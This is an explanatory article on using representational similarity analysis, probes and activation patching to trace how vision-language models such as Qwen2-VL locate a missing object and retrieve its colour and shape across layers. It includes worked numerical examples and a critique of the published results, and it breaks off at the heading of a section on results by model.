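# Using representational similarity analysis to trace object position and attributes through transformer layers

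## Representational similarity analysis and the transformer parts it is applied to

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is a method for studying what information shapes the activity inside a brain or an artificial neural network. A researcher presents a set of inputs, records the pattern of activity each one produces, and calculates how similar the patterns are for every pair of inputs. The researcher then compares the resulting table of similarities with the one a hypothesis predicts. For example, if a network encoded only an object's position, two images with an object in the same place would produce similar activity whatever the object looked like. A network that encoded only colour and shape would produce similar activity for two images of a red square, wherever the square was.

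Neuroscientists developed RSA for brain recordings, and AI researchers later adopted it. In 2025 and 2026, some of them used it to trace, layer by layer, how a model finds one object among several and describes it. Much of this work concerns the binding problem, the problem of keeping track of which features belong to the same object. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) illustrates it with an image of a red square and a blue circle. An image of a blue square and a red circle contains the same colours and shapes, so a model that only registers which features are present cannot tell the two images apart. An object's location is one thing that could link its colour to its shape.

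### Transformers and vision-language models

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It works on a sequence of tokens, which in text are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. A layer does not overwrite the vector at a token position. It computes something and adds the result:

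new vector = old vector + output of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward part

This running sum is the residual stream. Whatever an early layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, and this affects how to interpret similarity scores.

The feed-forward part of a layer processes each token position separately, while attention heads move information between positions. A layer usually has a few dozen heads running in parallel. At every position, a head computes three short vectors, called the query, key and value. The dot product of the query at position *i* with the key at position *j* sets how strongly the head copies from *j* to *i*. The head converts these products into weights that sum to one and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. It then multiplies this average by another matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at position *i*.

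In a standard language model, a head can copy only from the current token and earlier ones, so the last token of the prompt is the only position that can draw on the whole input. It is also where the model produces its answer. After the final layer, the network converts the vector at this position into one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means that token is more likely to come next.

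A vision-language model (VLM) puts a vision encoder in front of a language model. The vision encoder, usually a transformer itself, cuts the image into a grid of patches and computes vectors for them. A small adapter converts these vectors to the width the language model uses. The resulting vectors, called image tokens, enter the language model in the same sequence as the text tokens, so the same layers and attention heads process both.

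An object normally covers several patches, so no single image token holds all of it. Assouel and colleagues gave Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, an open VLM from Alibaba, captions to finish, such as "This is an image with a red square and a". This caption leaves out the other object, so attention heads have to carry the information about it from the image tokens to the last token. RSA is a way to find the layers where this happens. A researcher can apply it to the residual stream, which holds the sum of everything added so far, or to the output of one attention head, which is a single contribution to that sum.

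### Linear probes and activation patching

Two other methods appear beside RSA in most of this research.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property, such as an object's colour, from a model's activations. For each colour, it computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation vector, then picks the colour with the highest sum. Researchers use some of the trials to set the weights and measure the probe's accuracy on the rest. If the probe beats chance, the activation contains information about colour. Neuroscientists call the same technique decoding. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) points out that decoding gives only a lower bound on the information present, because a linear classifier misses anything that has a nonlinear relation to the activity. Researchers usually accept this limit because,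 as the paper also explains, a single downstream neuron or layer could plausibly read a linearly decodable feature.

A network may not use the information that a probe finds in it. Pohl and colleagues describe a brain area that receives spillover activity from another area. Someone could decode the stimulus from it, and perhaps the subject's behaviour too, even though the area does not contribute to the behaviour. Observation alone cannot rule this out, so an intervention is needed to show that the information is used. In a 1990 study of monkeys, Salzman, Britten and Newsome electrically stimulated neurons that respond most strongly to one direction of motion, and the monkeys' reports of what they saw shifted towards that direction.

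Activation patching is the equivalent for artificial networks, and is far easier to carry out. The researcher runs the model on one input and saves an activation, such as the output of one attention head at the last token, then runs the model on a different input, replaces the same activation with the saved one, and lets the rest of the network run. If the answer changes in the way a hypothesis predicts, the component has a causal role in producing it.

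Assouel and colleagues measure the change with a causal mediation score that they take from earlier work on language models. Let *a* be the normal answer and *a\** the answer that the hypothesis predicts after the patch. The score is

*s* = (logit of *a\** − logit of *a*, with the patch) − (logit of *a\** − logit of *a*, without it)

Suppose that without the patch, the model answers "red", with a logit of 6 for "red" and 2 for "blue". The difference is 2 − 6 = −4. If a patch meant to change the answer to "blue" brings the logits to 3 for "red" and 5 for "blue", the difference becomes 5 − 3 = 2, and the score is 2 − (−4) = 6. A score near zero means that the patch had little or no effect on the difference between the two logits.

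Patching is also limited, because its result depends on how the two inputs differ. If they differ in both position and colour, a large score does not show which of the two the component carried. Researchers therefore build pairs of inputs that differ in only one respect, and they often use RSA or probes first to get an idea of where to patch.

### Where RSA came from

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, proposed the method to connect three branches of neuroscience that were hard to relate to one another: brain measurement, behavioural measurement and computational modelling. Relating them was hard because nothing determines which unit in a computational model of vision corresponds to which voxel in a brain scan, where a voxel is a small cube of tissue containing a great many neurons. The same problem arises when comparing two people's brains,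 different species, or recordings from a scanner and an electrode.

Estimating a mapping from units to voxels is difficult and generally takes a separate set of experimental data, as Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) note in *Representational geometry*. RSA avoids the mapping by comparing tables of similarities between stimuli. Each table has one row and one column per stimulus, regardless of the system or its number of channels. If a person and a model see the same 50 pictures, each yields a 50 × 50 table, and one can compare the tables entry by entry. In their first demonstration, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini related scans of two visual areas of the human brain, early visual cortex and the fusiform face area, to models ranging from very simple to complex.

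The underlying idea is older. In *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues (2025) trace it to multidimensional scaling, which reconstructs a map of mental representations from people's judgements of similarity, and to second-order isomorphism. Under second-order isomorphism, the relations among mental representations match the relations among the things represented, so similar things have similar representations. The representation of a square need not itself be square.

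Testing a hypothesis about a single transformer raises the correspondence problem even though the residual stream has the same number of dimensions at every layer. The hypothesis that a layer encodes only position does not specify which of several thousand dimensions, or which mixtures of them, should carry "left". It does predict which pairs of trials should have similar representations, which is enough for RSA. RSA can also compare layers that encode the same information along different directions. If one layer stores position along one set of directions and another stores it along a rotated set, every cosine similarity between trials stays the same, because rotation preserves lengths and angles. Scores from different layers or heads are comparable in this sense even where the individual numbers in the vectors are not.

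### The procedure

Applied to a transformer, the method goes as follows.

1. Choose the trials. A trial is one input, such as an image with a prompt. The properties of interest should vary independently across trials. Pohl and colleagues give the example of testing for a neural code for ripeness with a species of apple whose red apples tend to be ripe and whose green ones are not. A response to colour would then pass for a response to ripeness. Images in which the red object is always on the left would cause the same confusion.
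2. Choose a token position, such as the last token, and a layer or attention head. Run the model on every trial and save the activation vector at that place. With *N* trials this gives *N* vectors.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of vectors *x* and *y*, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths: cos(*x*, *y*) = *x*·*y* / (‖*x*‖ ‖*y*‖). It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The resulting *N* × *N* table is the model similarity matrix.
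4. Build a target similarity matrix, the table one would expect if the activations encoded only one thing. For position, write 1 for each pair of trials with the object in the same place and 0 for every other pair. A graded version could make the expected similarity fall with the distance between the two places.
5. Take the entries above the diagonal from both tables and correlate the two lists, usually with the ordinary Pearson correlation. The result is the alignment score.
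6. Repeat for each layer, which gives a layer profile, or for each head, which gives a head profile.

Both tables are symmetric, so the entries below the diagonal repeat those above it. *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (Lin, 2023) therefore uses one triangle and leaves out the diagonal. With *N* trials, the triangle has *N*(*N* − 1)/2 entries, so 100 trials give 4,950 pairs. The basic procedure involves no training, so there is no classifier to fit and no held-out accuracy to check.

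Neuroscientists usually tabulate dissimilarities rather than similarities, such as one minus the correlation between two patterns. Replacing similarity with one minus similarity in both tables doesn't change the Pearson correlation between them. Neuroscientists also use the term "model" matrix differently. In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) use it for the table that is used to explain the data, whether that table comes from a verbal hypothesis, behaviour or the hidden layer of a neural network. In transformer research, the network is what is being explained. Its table is called the model similarity matrix here, and the hypothesis supplies the target.

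Assouel and colleagues followed this procedure with one target for spatial position and one for object features, at every layer of the residual stream.

### A worked example with four trials

A very small case shows what the numbers mean. Take four trials, each an image of a single object that is either on the left or on the right and either red or blue. Suppose that at some layer the cosine similarity of two trials is

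0.1 + 0.8 (if the side is the same) + 0.1 (if the colour is the same)

Both side and colour make a difference to the activations, and side makes a much bigger one. The model similarity matrix is:

| | Left red | Left blue | Right red | Right blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Left red** | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| **Left blue** | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| **Right red** | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| **Right blue** | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

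The position target has a 1 wherever two trials share a side and a 0 elsewhere. The colour target does the same for colour. Correlating each target with the table gives the alignment scores below, first over all 16 entries and then over the six distinct pairs. The last row comes from a regression on both targets at once.

| | Position | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment score, all 16 entries | 0.99 | 0.12 |
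| Alignment score, six distinct pairs | 0.99 | −0.40 |
| Regression coefficient, six distinct pairs | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The score of −0.40 is surprising, because sharing a colour makes two trials more alike by construction in this example. The two same-colour pairs each have a similarity of 0.2. The other four pairs have similarities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, which average 0.5. Correlating with the colour target amounts to comparing 0.2 with 0.5, so the score is negative. The other pairs have a higher average because they include both same-side pairs, and side affects similarity more than colour does.

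The two targets are correlated at −0.5. Each of the four trials differs from the others in side, colour or both, so a pair that shares a side cannot also share a colour. A strong position code therefore lowers the colour score. With these targets, the colour score is negative whenever the weight of colour is less than half the weight of side, so colour would need a weight above 0.4 here to get a positive score.

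Larger designs weaken the effect. With *k* places, *k* colours and one trial for each combination, the correlation between the two targets is −1/*k*. It is −0.5 with two places and two colours, the worst case, and −0.1 with ten of each. Using several different images for each combination also helps, since some pairs then share both properties.

The diagonal should be left out of the comparison between matrices, even though the targets are uncorrelated and the colour score is slightly positive when all 16 entries are included. Every vector has a similarity of 1 with itself, and every target also has 1 on its diagonal, so part of the agreement is there before anyone has run the model. For example, if all four trials in a layer were equally unlike one another, with a similarity of 0.1 for every pair, the layer would have no similarity structure that favours side or colour. It would still score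 0.58 for both position and colour over the full matrix. *Avoiding illusory effects in representational similarity analysis* (2017) makes the same point with a simulation in which including the diagonal produces convincing correlations between entirely unrelated data sets. The diagonal does have a legitimate use in brain research, where comparing repeated measurements of one condition shows how reliable they are.

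Regression deals with the overlap between targets directly. It looks for the constant and the two weights that, together, best reproduce the six similarities:

similarity = constant + *w*₁ × position target + *w*₂ × colour target

Pairs that share neither property have a similarity of 0.1, so the regression's constant is 0.1. Similarity is 0.1 higher for pairs that share only colour and 0.8 higher for pairs that share only side. The regression therefore gives colour a weight of 0.1 and side a weight of 0.8, exactly the weights used to construct the example.

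This works because squared distances add up over directions at right angles, a fact van den Bosch and colleagues use to justify weighted models in RSA. If side and colour occupy separate directions, the squared distance between two trials is the part due to side plus the part due to colour. For vectors of length 1 the squared distance is 2 − 2 × cosine similarity, so the same additivity holds for cosines. In the example, a difference in side adds 1.6 to the squared distance and a difference in colour adds 0.2, so trials that differ in both have a squared distance of 1.8. Van den Bosch and colleagues also observe that no weighting of features can push together two conditions that a feature separates, which is why they generally want such weights to be positive. By that reasoning, the −0.40 is a by-product of the position code and cannot reflect a reversed colour code.

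Neuroscientists have used this kind of regression with real data. *Complementary task representations in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* uses nine target matrices and a constant to model the similarities among 15 conditions, excluding the diagonal. It measures each target's contribution by comparing the squared error of the full model with the error when that target is left out.

However, regression cannot make up for a poor choice of trials. *Attentional amplification of neural codes for number independent of other quantities* reports an experiment on how the brain represents the number of items in a display. The design varied number, item size and the area of the display independently, but the target for number still correlated at 0.43 with the target for density and at 0.33 with the target for total surface area. The more two targets correlate, the less of the similarity structure a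 regression can attribute to either one alone.

The four-trial design would also miss it if the network had a separate code for each combination, such as red-on-the-left, with nothing in common between combinations. Such a code would raise each trial's similarity only to itself, on the diagonal. Detecting it takes at least two different trials with the same combination.

### What a low score leaves open

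Activations made by adding three mutually perpendicular components can produce the table above. The first component has squared length 0.1 and is the same in every trial. The second has squared length 0.8 and points in one direction for left and a perpendicular direction for right. The third has squared length 0.1 and does the same for red and blue. Each activation vector then has length 1, and the cosine similarities are exactly those in the table.

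A linear probe for colour would get every trial right by measuring how far each vector extends in the "red" direction and subtracting how far it extends in the "blue" direction. A probe for side would also be right every time. The information-theoretic measures of Pohl and colleagues would not distinguish between the two properties either. Each property carries one bit and can be inferred from the activation without error, so both have a sensitivity of 1. Each also accounts for one of the two bits by which the four activations differ, so both have a specificity of 0.5. Their alignment scores, however, are 0.99 and −0.40.

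The scores differ because RSA depends on the size of differences. Side accounts for eight ninths of the variance among the four vectors and colour for one ninth. Nili and colleagues describe the distance matrix as capturing which distinctions a representation emphasises and which it de-emphasises. The alignment score likewise reflects how much of the variation in similarity follows the target, so a low or even negative score does not show that the information is absent.

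This can make layer profiles misleading, because layers add to the residual stream. Suppose that at an earlier layer the shared, side and colour components each have a squared length of 0.1. Over the six distinct pairs, position and colour both score 0.5. If the following layers only increase the side component's squared length to 0.8, the colour score falls from 0.5 to −0.40, even though the colour component has not changed. Someone looking only at the profile might conclude that the network had discarded colour once it had found the position. Regression keeps the colour coefficient positive, but the coefficient still drops from 0.33 to 0.10, because cosine similarity divides by the vectors' lengths, which have increased.

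A rise in a profile can also have more than one cause. At the last token, attention heads may have copied in new information, or information that was already there may have become a larger part of the representation. A probe trained at each layer can help separate these cases, since its accuracy would jump in the first case and could stay level in the second.

The absolute size of a score also needs careful interpretation. In *Effect sizes from representational similarity analysis are too small*, Thornton generated pairs of random variables with known correlations, turned each variable into a set of distances and correlated the distances. The result was close to the square of the original correlation. A correlation of 0.70 between the underlying dimensions thus shrinks to 0.49 between the distance matrices, a value that Kriegeskorte and colleagues reported for human and monkey visual cortex.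 Thornton relied on simulations and had no proof, but the rule is exact in large samples with squared differences and normally distributed variables. Targets made of ones and zeros do not meet those conditions, so squaring is only a rough guide for them. Still, a score of 0.3 or 0.4 may understate how closely activations are related to position.

A clearly positive score is weak evidence on its own. Nili and colleagues call explaining some of the variance in a brain representation "a very low bar", since many different models will do so, and they recommend comparing several candidates on the same data. For a transformer, this means comparing the scores for position, colour and any other property that could make the same trials look alike, such as the wording of the prompt.

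## Finding the missing object: position and feature profiles in Qwen2-VL

Assouel and colleagues posted their paper in June 2025 and a longer version that December, with Yoshua Bengio added as a fourth author. ICLR, a machine learning conference, chose it for a talk in 2026. The main model in both versions is Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, whose language model has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27.

### The task and the images

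The model has to finish a caption that names every object in an image except one. If the image shows a red square, a blue circle and a green triangle, and the prompt is "This image contains a red square, a blue circle and a", the correct continuation is "green triangle". To produce it, the model has to match the descriptions in the prompt to objects in the image and identify the one left over.

The images are 2 × 2 or 3 × 3 grids with a coloured shape in every cell. Each shape covers 56 × 56 pixels, or four image patches. A dataset has *N* different objects, where *N* is the number of cells in the grid, and every image shows all *N*. Assouel and colleagues made each object the missing one in each cell equally often, and shuffled the other objects over the remaining cells. With *K* images for every combination of missing object and cell, a dataset has *K* × *N* × *N* trials, which is 1,600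 for the 2 × 2 grid (*K* = 100) and 4,050 for the 3 × 3 grid (*K* = 50). Each grid size has one version with clearly distinct objects and another in which objects share colours and shapes, for studying binding errors.

Pairing every object with every cell removes most of the problem in the four-trial example, where "same side" and "same colour" correlated at −0.5. In the 2 × 2 dataset, "same cell" and "same object" correlate at only −0.002. A strong position code can still pull the features' score towards zero, but it can no longer make the score clearly negative. The diagonal also hardly matters here, since it makes up 0.06% of a table with 1,600 rows and 1,600 columns.

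### The target matrices

Assouel and colleagues took activations from the last token of the prompt and from the comma after each description. A comma carries little meaning of its own, but attention heads can gather information there about the object just described. The target matrices refer to that object at a comma and to the missing object at the last token.

For a pair of trials, the entries are

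position target = 1 − (distance between the object's places in the two trials) / (largest such distance)

feature target = ½ × (1 if the colour is the same, otherwise 0) + ½ × (1 if the shape is the same, otherwise 0)

On a 2 × 2 grid, the position target is 1 for the same cell, 0.29 for neighbouring cells and 0 for diagonally opposite cells. If all objects differ in both colour and shape, the feature target is 1 for the same object and 0 for any other. If objects share features, it can also be 0.5.

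Because the position target is graded by distance, peak heights are not comparable between grids. A network that gave every cell its own vector, at right angles to all the others, would identify the cell perfectly but encode nothing about the distances between cells. It would score 0.95 against this target on a 2 × 2 grid but only 0.69 on a 3 × 3 grid. A high score on the 2 × 2 grid is therefore no evidence that the network represents distance. The layers at which the curves peak are more informative than their heights.

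### The layer profile

In Qwen2-VL, position alignment at the tokens that follow an object's description peaks in layers 14–17. At the last token, alignment with the missing object's position peaks in layers 18–21, and alignment with its colour and shape peaks in layers 23–26.

Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, gives a similar result. Assouel and colleagues ran 7,200 trials with six objects in a 3 × 2 arrangement and plotted the last-token vectors along the top two directions. At layer 19 the trials form separate clusters by position, while colours and shapes overlap completely. At layer 27 they cluster by colour and shape instead, and the positions overlap. Position information may still be present at layer 27 in directions with less variance. The fall in the position score doesn't show that this information is lost either,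 because a growing feature component can lower the score.

Assouel and colleagues explain the profile with three stages, in which the model passes along a position ID, an internal vector that marks an object's place whatever the object looks like:

1. ID retrieval. At the tokens describing an object, attention heads match the description to the image and copy in the position ID of the matching object.
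2. ID selection. At the last token, heads use the IDs of the objects already described to compute the ID of the missing one.
3. Feature retrieval. Later heads use that ID to find the right image tokens and copy the object's colour and shape to the last token.

In the Qwen models, these IDs follow an object's place relative to other objects more closely than its place in the image.

In their June 2025 preprint, Assouel and colleagues described only two stages, both at the last token. The model computes the position of the missing object, with position alignment peaking at layer 19, and then retrieves the object's features. They examined the caption tokens separately, in their analysis of binding errors. At those tokens, object features dominated in early layers and position in intermediate ones. The early feature alignment is unsurprising, since the caption states the colour and shape, but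 the caption never mentions position, so that information must have come from the image. An appendix identified "semantic matching heads", mainly in layers 15–17, that bring it to the caption tokens. The conference paper calls these ID retrieval heads and makes ID retrieval the first of its three stages.

### Other models and an independent reproduction

The preprint covered only Qwen2-VL. For the conference paper, Assouel and colleagues also computed last-token profiles for Qwen2.5-VL with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters, LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Idefics2-8B. In all of them, alignment with position peaks before alignment with features, so the order is unlikely to be a quirk of one training run, although four of the seven models belong to the Qwen family.

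A 2026 blog post, *Reproduction of "Visual symbolic mechanisms"*, reports an independent attempt to repeat the experiments. The three peaks again came in the expected order, but LLaVA-1.5-7B gave weaker results than in the paper, especially for position at the last token. In Qwen2-VL, the feature score at the last token peaked in the last layers, as published, but also in the first few layers. This early peak fits poorly with the three-stage account, in which the last token has no features of the missing object until the model has selected its position. The information in the caption alone could help explain it.

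All these profiles are for the residual stream. The conference paper's methods appendix states that all the RSA used the residual stream, but it also describes an analysis of the attention blocks with one score per head per layer, which would be a head profile. The preprint's protocol more explicitly specifies extracting every head's output vector and comparing it across trials. Neither version includes a head profile. Their evidence about individual heads comes from patching and attention weights, so claims that a particular head "encodes position" are not based on RSA here.

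### Patching individual heads

Assouel and colleagues looked for the heads behind each stage using the causal mediation score, which measures how far a patch shifts the logits towards the predicted answer. They patched one head at a time on a two-object version of the task and averaged over 50 samples per condition.

For an image with an orange triangle on the left and a purple one on the right, the normal completion of the prompt "In this image there is an orange triangle and a" is "purple".

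To find ID retrieval heads, the researchers run the same prompt on an image in which the triangles have swapped places. They save a head's output at the tokens describing the orange triangle and insert it at the same tokens in the original run. If the head retrieves the position ID of the described object, the original run now represents the orange triangle as being on the right. Later heads should then select the left as the missing object's position. In the original image, the orange triangle is on the left, so the model should answer "orange".

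The patch for ID selection heads uses the same images and prompt but is applied at the last token. In the swapped image, the missing purple triangle is on the left. Inserting "left" into the original run should lead the model to the orange triangle, so the predicted answer is again "orange".

For feature retrieval heads, the other image keeps both objects in place but makes the missing triangle pink. The patch is again at the last token, and the predicted answer is "pink".

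The heads with high scores are in roughly the layers that the RSA profile suggests:

| Stage | Token position | Highest alignment | Main layers of the heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID retrieval | Description of an object | Position, layers 14–17 | 12–16 |
| ID selection | Last token | Position, layers 18–21 | 18–19 |
| Feature retrieval | Last token | Features, layers 23–26 | 20–27 |

Each group of heads starts at or slightly before the corresponding peak, as expected if their outputs build up in the residual stream. The exact boundaries are less certain. In the preprint, the ID selection heads were in layers 18–21 and the heads at the description tokens were in layers 15–17. The researchers had patched only the colour word when locating the description-token heads, which could account for some of the shift to layers 12–16.

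Single heads often have small effects, particularly in the early stages. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the highest scores in the conference paper are about 0.2 for ID retrieval heads, 0.5 for ID selection heads and 2 for feature retrieval heads. A change of 0.2 in a logit difference will rarely change the answer. Early heads should score somewhat lower because the effect of an early patch has to pass through all the later stages, while a feature retrieval head writes almost directly to the output. But the low scores also suggest that many heads contribute to the early stages.

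The attention weights in the preprint support the proposed roles. From the last token, the five highest-scoring position ID heads (the earlier name for ID selection heads) attended mainly to the caption's description of the previous object. These heads compute a position, and the caption tokens should contain the IDs of the described objects. The top five feature retrieval heads attended mainly to the image tokens of the object about to be described.

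*Reproduction of "Visual symbolic mechanisms"* reports the same trend for Qwen2-VL, but in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and LLaVA-OneVision the three kinds of head were mixed together across layers. The reproduction gives only weak evidence about the heads, because a limited budget allowed just one sample per condition, so noise could easily have caused the mixing.

The reproduction also differs from the original study on counting. Assouel and colleagues set the outputs of some heads in Qwen2.5-VL-32B to zero, then asked the model to list and count the objects in an image. Removing the 250 heads with the highest mediation scores, out of 2,560, reduced accuracy to zero, while removing the 500 lowest-scoring heads left it close to 70%. In the reproduction, removing high-scoring and low-scoring heads had similar effects, so the role of the high-scoring heads in counting remains unsettled.

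### Swapping position IDs in photorealistic images

Coloured shapes on a plain grid are an easy case, so Assouel and colleagues also tested the account on 200 images made with a 3D graphics engine. Each image shows two animals of different colours against a realistic beach, salt desert or museum background. The animals are camels, dolphins or elephants, coloured green, red or white. Their exact positions vary, but one is always clearly on the left and the other on the right.

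Instead of copying a head's output from one other image, they constructed the change from averages. For each head they averaged the output over several images with position ID 0 and over several with ID 1. They then changed the output during a new run:

new output = old output + α × (average for the new ID − average for the original ID)

Here α sets the strength of the change. For example, if the caption is "There is a red dolphin and a" and the other animal has ID 1, subtracting the average for ID 1 and adding the average for ID 0 should make the model say "red dolphin" again. For feature retrieval heads, they changed the query instead of the output, because they propose that these heads use the position ID to look up image tokens.

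The intervention worked in over 79% of cases for all three kinds of head and all seven models. Averaging makes this result more informative than a swap between two particular images. The averaged images share a position but differ in animal and colour, so the average retains little about any one animal or colour. Such a vector could hardly redirect the model to an animal of any colour unless the heads encoded position independently of appearance.

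The 79% figure is somewhat flattering, though, because Assouel and colleagues tried a range of values for α and for the number of heads to change, then reported the best combination for each model and kind of head. *Reproduction of "Visual symbolic mechanisms"* did not find the same effect for ID retrieval heads in the LLaVA models.

### How the caption gives away the missing object

The feature score at the last token could reflect the caption rather than the image. Every image in a dataset contains the same *N* objects, and the caption names *N* − 1 of them, so anyone with the full list of objects could identify the missing one from the caption alone. The model doesn't have this list, but the score depends only on which trials have similar activations, and trials with the same missing object always have captions that name the same objects.

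Consider four objects that differ in both colour and shape. Suppose the last token held nothing but a tally of the objects that the caption has named, with a 1 for each named object and a 0 for the other:

| Missing object | Red circle | Green triangle | Blue square | Purple star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Green triangle | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue square | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
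| Purple star | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Two trials with the same missing object have identical tallies, so their cosine similarity is 1. Trials with different missing objects have two 1s in common. Their dot product is 2 and each vector has length √3, so the cosine similarity is 2/3. The feature target for these pairs is 1 and 0, which means that

cosine similarity = 2/3 + 1/3 × feature target

The Pearson correlation does not change when values are shifted by a constant or scaled by a positive factor, so the alignment score is exactly 1. A network that encoded only the words in the caption would therefore get a perfect score for encoding an object's features without locating the object.

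Sharing features between objects doesn't help. Suppose the four objects are a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle, and the last token holds a count of each colour word and shape word. If the red square is missing, the caption contains "red" once, "blue" twice, "square" once and "circle" twice. The cosine similarity between two trials is 1 if the missing objects are the same, 0.9 if they share one feature and 0.8 if they share none. These values equal 0.8 + 0.2 × feature target, so the alignment score is again 1.

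The layer order provides some evidence against this explanation. The last token has access to the caption's words from the first attention layer onwards, so a simple summary of them could appear early, but in the published profile the feature score peaks only after the position score. However, the early second peak in the reproduction is what a caption summary would produce. The caption's words are the most likely source of that peak, since every image shows the same objects and the image alone does not determine which one is missing. The model is also not supposed to have selected a position yet at that depth.

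A caption summary could also contribute to the late peak. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that language models suppress answers they have already given. A late signal against repeating "red", "green" and "blue" would have the same similarity structure as the tally. This signal can't be the whole explanation, because in the preprint Qwen2-VL names the missing object correctly in 99% of trials on 3 × 3 grids of distinct objects. By the final layer, the vector at the last token has to determine the right colour. But RSA cannot separate that colour's contribution to the score from the contribution of the words to avoid.

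The patching experiments answer the objection much better. When the two runs differ only in where the objects are, the caption and the missing object are the same in both, so a tally of words would also be the same and patching it would change nothing. When the missing triangle is purple in one image and pink in the other, the caption is still "an orange triangle and a" in both runs, so a head output that moves the answer from "purple" to "pink" must carry information from the image. Features from the image therefore do reach the last token in layers 20–27, which include the layers of the late feature peak. The experiments don't show what share of the alignment score these features account for, because they used a different dataset with only two objects.

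### Places already named or the place chosen next

Position alignment at the last token cannot come from a tally of words. The caption never mentions places, and the missing object appears in every cell equally often, so such a tally would score about zero against the position target. But the alignment could come from a tally of the three named objects' places, similar in form to the tally of objects above. Because the grid is always full, those three places determine the fourth. On a 2 × 2 grid, this tally and separate codes for the missing object's place would both score 0.95, so the score cannot distinguish them.

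The position peak in layers 18–21 could thus reflect a choice ("the missing object is at the bottom right") or only the information needed to make it ("the other three cells are taken"). The patching condition for ID selection heads doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. With two objects, inserting "the right is taken" and inserting "the missing object is on the left" both lead to the answer "orange". Either way, the information has come from the image, but the result doesn't show that these heads make a selection, as their name implies.

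Another patching experiment on the same model helps here because its prompts don't list any objects. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, gave Qwen2-VL-7B an image of three coloured squares and asked for the colour of one, identified by its direction from another. They took the whole residual stream vector at the last token from a second run, with different colours and a different direction, and inserted it into the original run. Up to layer 19, the answer stayed the same. In layers 20–22, the model gave the colour of the square in the original image at the position the second question asked about. From layer 23 on, it gave the colour from the second image. With no named objects to exclude, the vector in layers 20–22 had to carry the position of the answer. These layers agree well with the RSA peaks, at layers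 18–21 for position and 23–26 for features.

When a model does have to keep track of what it has named, it can record its progress in one layer and choose the next item in a later one. Gandikota and colleagues studied this in Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer model with 36 layers. Their images are strips of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and the model lists the letters in all panels with a given shape, from left to right. They took the residual stream vector at the comma after an answer in one run and inserted it at the colon in a second run, which had not yet written anything. The two runs asked about different shapes and had no letters in common, so a record of the words already used would not have helped. At layer 20, the patch made the second run skip its first panel in 91% of cases, because the first run had already answered from a panel in that position. From layer 22, the patch instead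 made the second run go straight to the panel that was next on the first run's list. In this model, at least, the vector at the comma first holds a record of progress and then, in later layers, the position of the next panel to read.

A further experiment tested what the record consists of. One run had written the letters from panels 2 and 4. The other had not started, and its matching panels were 1, 2, 3 and 6. If the first run's comma held a count of two answers, the second run should skip two matching panels and go to panel 3. If it held the set of panels already used, the second run should start at panel 1, which is not in that set. If it held a point in the image up to which the list was complete, the second run should go to panel 6. At layers 13–18, the second run went to panel 3, as a count would predict, in 78–91% of cases. At layer 20 it went to panel 6 in 98.4% of cases, and it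 chose panel 1 in at most 1.2%.

Such a marker would suit Qwen2-VL too, because it has a preferred order. In their preprint, Assouel and colleagues found that when given an open-ended prompt and a 2 × 2 grid, the model described the objects row by row in every test image. One head in layer 17 attended from the description of an object to the image tokens of the next object in that order. But a single marker is not enough to solve the missing-object task, because the missing object can come before some of the named ones. Qwen3-VL also uses more than the marker. When Gandikota and colleagues supplied answers out of order, it usually still avoided the panels already named. So the choice depends on some information about individual named objects, and the position score at the last token may include it.

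Changing the images would remove most of the confound in the feature score. If each image contained four objects drawn at random from a pool of eight, any of five missing objects could follow the same caption. A pure tally of named objects would then have an alignment score of about 0.09 with the feature target, instead of 1.

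## Testing whether position is coded relative to other objects or to the image

In the images used for the layer profiles, the objects fill the whole grid, so the top-left object of the group is also at the top left of the image. A high position score could therefore mean that the activations encode an object's place relative to the other objects, or its place in the image. Assouel and colleagues ran a separate experiment to distinguish the two, again asking the model to name the missing object.

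### Four arrangements that share the centre cell

Each image shows four objects in a 2 × 2 block in one corner of a 3 × 3 grid. The centre cell is part of the block in all four possible arrangements, but the central object's place within the block changes. It is the bottom-right object when the block is at the top left of the grid, and the top-left object when the block is at the bottom right.

Suppose the central object is the missing one. If the model codes absolute position, the last-token activations should be similar in all four arrangements. If it codes relative position, they should differ between arrangements, and the activation for a central object at the bottom right of its block should resemble those for other bottom-right objects.

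The relative target matrix uses places within the 2 × 2 block, and the absolute target matrix uses places in the 3 × 3 grid. With the same distance formula as in the main experiment, some pairs of trials have these entries:

| Missing object in the two trials | Relative target | Absolute target |
|---|---|---|
| Central object; block at top left and at bottom right | 0 | 1 |
| Central object; block at top left and at top right | 0.29 | 1 |
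| Top-left object of the block; block at top left and at bottom right | 1 | 0.50 |
| Objects in opposite corners of the grid | 0 | 0 |

RSA alone cannot settle this question using only trials where the central object is missing. Across those trials, every entry of the absolute target is 1, and correlation with a constant is undefined. Computing the absolute score therefore also requires trials where other objects are missing.

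### Results by model

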